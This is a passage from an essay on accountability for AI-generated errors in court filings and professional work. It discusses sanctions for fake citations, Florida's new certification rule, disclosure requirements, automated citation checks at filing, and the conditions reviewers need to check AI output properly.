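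The courts have also used sanctions other than the tariff. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) describes two orders from the state's highest court. In one, the court dismissed the petition of a party who had repeatedly cited false authorities, even when ordered to explain them. In the other, it let a party who had accounted for each citation and paid $500 file a corrected document. In *Williams v. Honl*, the Court of Appeals considered for the first time whether to award the opponent's legal fees instead of, or in addition to, a payment to the court, and it awarded $8,044.25. A fee award helps the opponent more than the tariff does, because tariff payments go only to the court.

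### Florida's new promise

The Florida Supreme Court's *In re* (2026) amended the state's rule on signing court papers, with effect from 15 June 2026. Anyone who signed a document was already stating that they had read it, that they were not filing it to cause delay, and that to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief" there were good grounds for it. They now also state that the legal authorities in the document "exist and are accurately cited".

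The new promise is not limited to what the signer believes, so a signer who cites a nonexistent case has broken it, however sincerely they trusted the software. That is fair, because anyone with access to a database can look up a case in minutes. The meaning of "accurately cited" is less clear. Ana has kept her promise in case B if it means the right name, volume and page, but if it also requires that the case support the point, she has broken a promise that no amount of care could have guaranteed. Under the rule, judges "may" impose sanctions after hearing from the signer, so a judge could still decline to punish her.

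This adds little to lawyers' duties, which already forbid invented citations, but it specifies exactly what to check. It could do more for people who represent themselves, since it applies to them too and many have never heard that AI invents cases. But any signature includes the promise, so a person can make it without ever seeing it. Courts should print it next to the signature line.

Other courts are moving in the same direction. New York has amended its rules to address citations to fictitious authority, according to the NY Daily Record (2026). The day after Florida's decision, Patricia Barksdale, a federal judge there, asked the federal rules committee to consider a similar addition to Rule 11 (*Rules Suggestion*, 2026). Her draft begins with Rule 11's existing wording, under which signers certify a paper only to the best of their knowledge. That would be gentler than Florida's version,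 and a lawyer who looked up every case would not be at risk under it. The committee was due to consider the suggestion in October 2026, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations*.

### Is it enough to disclose the use of AI?

Several local courts in Florida had required people to disclose their use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate. The Florida Supreme Court called these orders reasonable but barred courts from imposing them, saying they had created a patchwork of obligations.

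A stronger argument against disclosure is that the judge learns very little from it. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work. If 90 of every 100 briefs carry a statement that AI helped to write them, a judge who checks only those briefs saves a tenth of the work of checking them all. The statement may also prejudice the judge. In the experiments on credit and blame, British participants blamed people more for harmful output if those people had used AI at all.

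Raymond Brescia, a law professor whose work Rodriguez discusses, defends disclosure rules as a complement to sanctions because they apply before a filing does any harm. A disclosure form may remind a lawyer to check the draft, but Florida's promise does so more directly because it is about the check itself.

Disclosure is more useful when it identifies work that nobody has checked. In *Responsibility is the Human Moat*, the software tester James Bach (2026) presents principles he wrote with two colleagues. The three see no need to tell clients about AI they have used responsibly, but would warn clients if they could not assure the quality of the work. Shen and colleagues gave readers such a warning by stating that no person had checked their AI models' classifications.

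A signer can also certify what she did instead of promising a result. In *Ringo*, Lagesen let the lawyer file a new brief only if he certified that he had drafted it without generative AI, had read every source it cited, and had verified that each one existed. The ban on AI drafting would be far too strict as a general rule, but certifying that the sources were read suits Ana's three cases well. She would be lying if she certified this in case A, but in case B she could do so truthfully even though she had missed an error. In case C, where her supervisor gives her an hour and orders her to sign, she could tell him that she would have to make a false statement to the court, which is harder to dismiss than a request for more time.

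The drawback is that reading 20 decisions in full may take a day. Requiring the signer to certify only that they had read the passages the brief relies on, and enough of the surrounding text to understand them, would catch most of the same errors with much less work.

### Checking citations at filing

Courts could look up the citations before a brief reaches the judge. The free lookup tool that Hicks describes checks one citation at a time, but software developers can use another version to check a whole brief. An electronic filing system could run this check when somebody uploads a document and list the cases it cannot find.

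The system should flag citations it cannot find for the lawyer to verify, rather than reject the filing. Suppose 1,000 briefs contain 20,000 citations, of which 100 are invented, and the database lacks 2% of the real decisions. The system would flag the 100 invented citations and 398 real ones, so only about one flag in five would identify an invented case. A lawyer could clear a false alarm in a few minutes by supplying a link to an official copy. Pasted text should not be enough, because the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* answered a request for the decisions with excerpts that ChatGPT had invented.

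Databases can also contain fake cases. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling as a warning, and Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases, copied its full text and added links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed it within a few days, according to UNC Law Library. Both have also occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same volume and page number, so a filing system has to compare the parties' names as well as the numbers.

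Even a perfect lookup would catch only one of the four types of mistake that Hicks lists. Another is relying on a decision that a later court has overturned. Commercial services called citators track such decisions, and the non-profit behind the lookup tool is building and testing a free one. A filing system could eventually include that check too. Even with both checks, it would miss misstated holdings and weak arguments, and it would not have caught the invented witnesses in Oscar Sandoval's murder appeal.

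Some lawyers may read less of the cases they cite once the system has found them all. The confirmation should therefore state that the cases exist but that the system has not checked whether they support the brief. With that warning, a check at filing seems the most worthwhile of these reforms, because it adds almost no burden for honest filers and helps people without a lawyer at least as much as it helps large firms.

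### Science and the Linux kernel

Researchers work under the same full-responsibility rule. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has held since 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Authors are responsible for any text that AI helped to write, and must disclose how they used AI. arXiv, a free online archive of research papers, holds each author fully responsible for everything in a paper, regardless of how they produced it. Authors now often declare this responsibility in their papers. In *AI Workslop*, Karl de Fine Licht (2026) states that he used ChatGPT and Claude to proofread the article, then reviewed the text, and "takes full responsibility" for it.

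Science differs from the courts mainly in how it enforces the rule, because a careless author loses the publication and usually pays no fine. In 2025 the organisers of ICLR, a large AI conference, announced that they would reject papers with invented references without review. arXiv's computer science section, overwhelmed by papers that AI had made easy to write, stopped accepting review articles and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them.

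The Linux kernel project combines several of these approaches. A contributor names the AI tool in an "Assisted-by" line and personally signs off on the code. Then a maintainer, the developer in charge of that part of the kernel, decides whether to accept it. If the maintainer finds a mistake, no user runs the faulty code. By contrast, when a judge fines a lawyer for a false brief, the opposing side has usually already spent time answering it.

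Review before release shifts work onto the reviewers. De Fine Licht cites research by Baltes and colleagues in which developers complained that code had become easy to generate but burdensome to review. Suppose a review takes an hour, one contribution in 50 has a serious defect, and reviewers catch half of those. They then spend 100 hours for each serious defect they catch. That time is well spent on an operating system that runs on billions of devices, but not on an internal memo. Contributors may also check their work less if they expect somebody else to check it.

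Courts can't fully copy this system. A person whose brief a court refuses may miss a deadline and lose a valid claim, while the author of a rejected conference paper can submit it elsewhere. Courts also have to hear people who have a right to bring a case, so they can't ignore someone who keeps sending bad work, as an editor can. They can adopt the check before release, but they still need penalties for bad work that gets through.

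### Time, evidence and the power to refuse

None of these changes would give Ana more than an hour in case C. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, a paper on how smaller companies can introduce AI agents, propose conditions that would. An organisation that expects a person to review AI output has to provide:

- time;
- criteria for judging the output;
- access to the evidence;
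- training;
- authority to reject or correct the output.

Koch and Wellbrock write that unless their conditions are met, the reviewer is "formally responsible but practically powerless". Bach likewise insists that people who use AI agents must actually be able to reject the work, because otherwise they are scapegoats. Koch and Wellbrock have not tested whether their conditions reduce errors, but it is hard to see how anyone could review a brief properly without them.

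In case C, Ana has the training, knows what a sound citation looks like, and can open the cited cases. But she lacks the time, and her supervisor's order takes away her practical authority to reject the draft. In cases A and B, she meets all the conditions. The conditions therefore distinguish a lawyer who chose not to check from one who had no real chance to.

If the firm did not meet the conditions, Ana would still have to explain to the judge what she did in that hour, but her supervisor and the firm would bear most of the penalty for the brief. Rule 11 already lets judges divide a sanction this way. To make the conditions effective, courts could presume that the firm should pay unless it shows that it met them. The firm should have the burden of proof because it has the records of deadlines and workloads.

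Some of that evidence could come from tracking how often reviewers override the AI agent, as Koch and Wellbrock recommend. If a firm's junior lawyers never change anything in hundreds of drafts, either the software is remarkably good or nobody is really reviewing its work, and checking a sample of the drafts would show which.

### When should organisations punish careless AI work?

De Fine Licht reaches a similar conclusion about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks adequate but lacks the substance the task needs. In a US survey he cites, 52.5% of full-time desk workers admitted passing on AI-generated work they thought was careless, poor or unhelpful. Those who had received such work in the past month estimated that it took up about 3.3 hours of their time a month.

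De Fine Licht argues that people who receive workslop can't reliably infer that the sender was lazy, though they tend to, because a hollow report can come from someone who did not care or from someone who worked hard without enough time or training. He judges the act by how serious the harm is, whether the sender could reasonably have avoided it, and whether it would have happened without AI. A worker who saves 30 minutes by sending an unchecked draft that wastes an hour of a colleague's time has usually done wrong, but she may not deserve blame if her manager left her no realistic alternative.

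Managers control deadlines, workloads, training and performance targets, so de Fine Licht wants organisations to change these first. He also thinks punishment can make the problem worse, because workers who fear blame will not tell their manager that a deadline leaves no time for checking. In the same survey, people who felt less safe speaking up at work tended to send more workslop, although this does not show that one caused the other.

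He would reserve formal sanctions for two situations. One is serious, avoidable harm in high-stakes work such as medicine or law, provided the worker is really to blame. The other is repeated, deliberate offloading of work onto colleagues for personal gain, which can justify a sanction even when the stakes are low. In both situations, the organisation should first deal with its own part in the problem.

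Court filings are high-stakes, and Ana's opponent has not agreed to exchange rough drafts, as colleagues might. On this account, a sanction would be appropriate in case A, while in case C it should fall mainly on the supervisor. De Fine Licht's order of steps does not suit courts, because a judge can't wait for a firm to reform before dealing with a false brief. A judge can punish the lawyer and require reform at the same time, as in the Kansas patent case *Lexos*, where the lead lawyer had to pay a fine and certify his firm's new procedures.

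### "You rushed us"

These conditions could worsen a problem that Bach describes. Using AI responsibly takes time, but managers adopt it to save time, so they tend to reward people for using it irresponsibly. When something goes wrong, managers blame workers for doing bad work, and workers blame managers for rushing them. If courts accept a lack of time as an excuse, careless lawyers will claim they were in a hurry.

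Many lawyers who had no time to check a brief would have nobody else to blame, because they practise alone and set their own workloads. They should have taken on fewer cases or asked for an extension. Solo practices made up about half of Pfefferkorn's sample.

In larger firms, the excuse would only move the penalty from one identifiable person to another. The judge can question both Ana and her supervisor, and can penalize both if both were careless. Courts could also give more weight to complaints made before anyone found the error. Ana could send her supervisor a short message saying that she had checked four of the 20 citations and needed until the next day for the rest. He would then have to decide whether to file the brief anyway, and could not claim later that he did not know the checking was unfinished.

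Some junior lawyers will be too afraid to send that message, and courts should not treat their silence as proof that they had enough time. If the firm has to show that it gave them a fair chance to check, a few careless juniors will escape a fine they deserved. That is tolerable because the firm can discipline them itself and can tell more easily than a judge who was careless and who was rushed.
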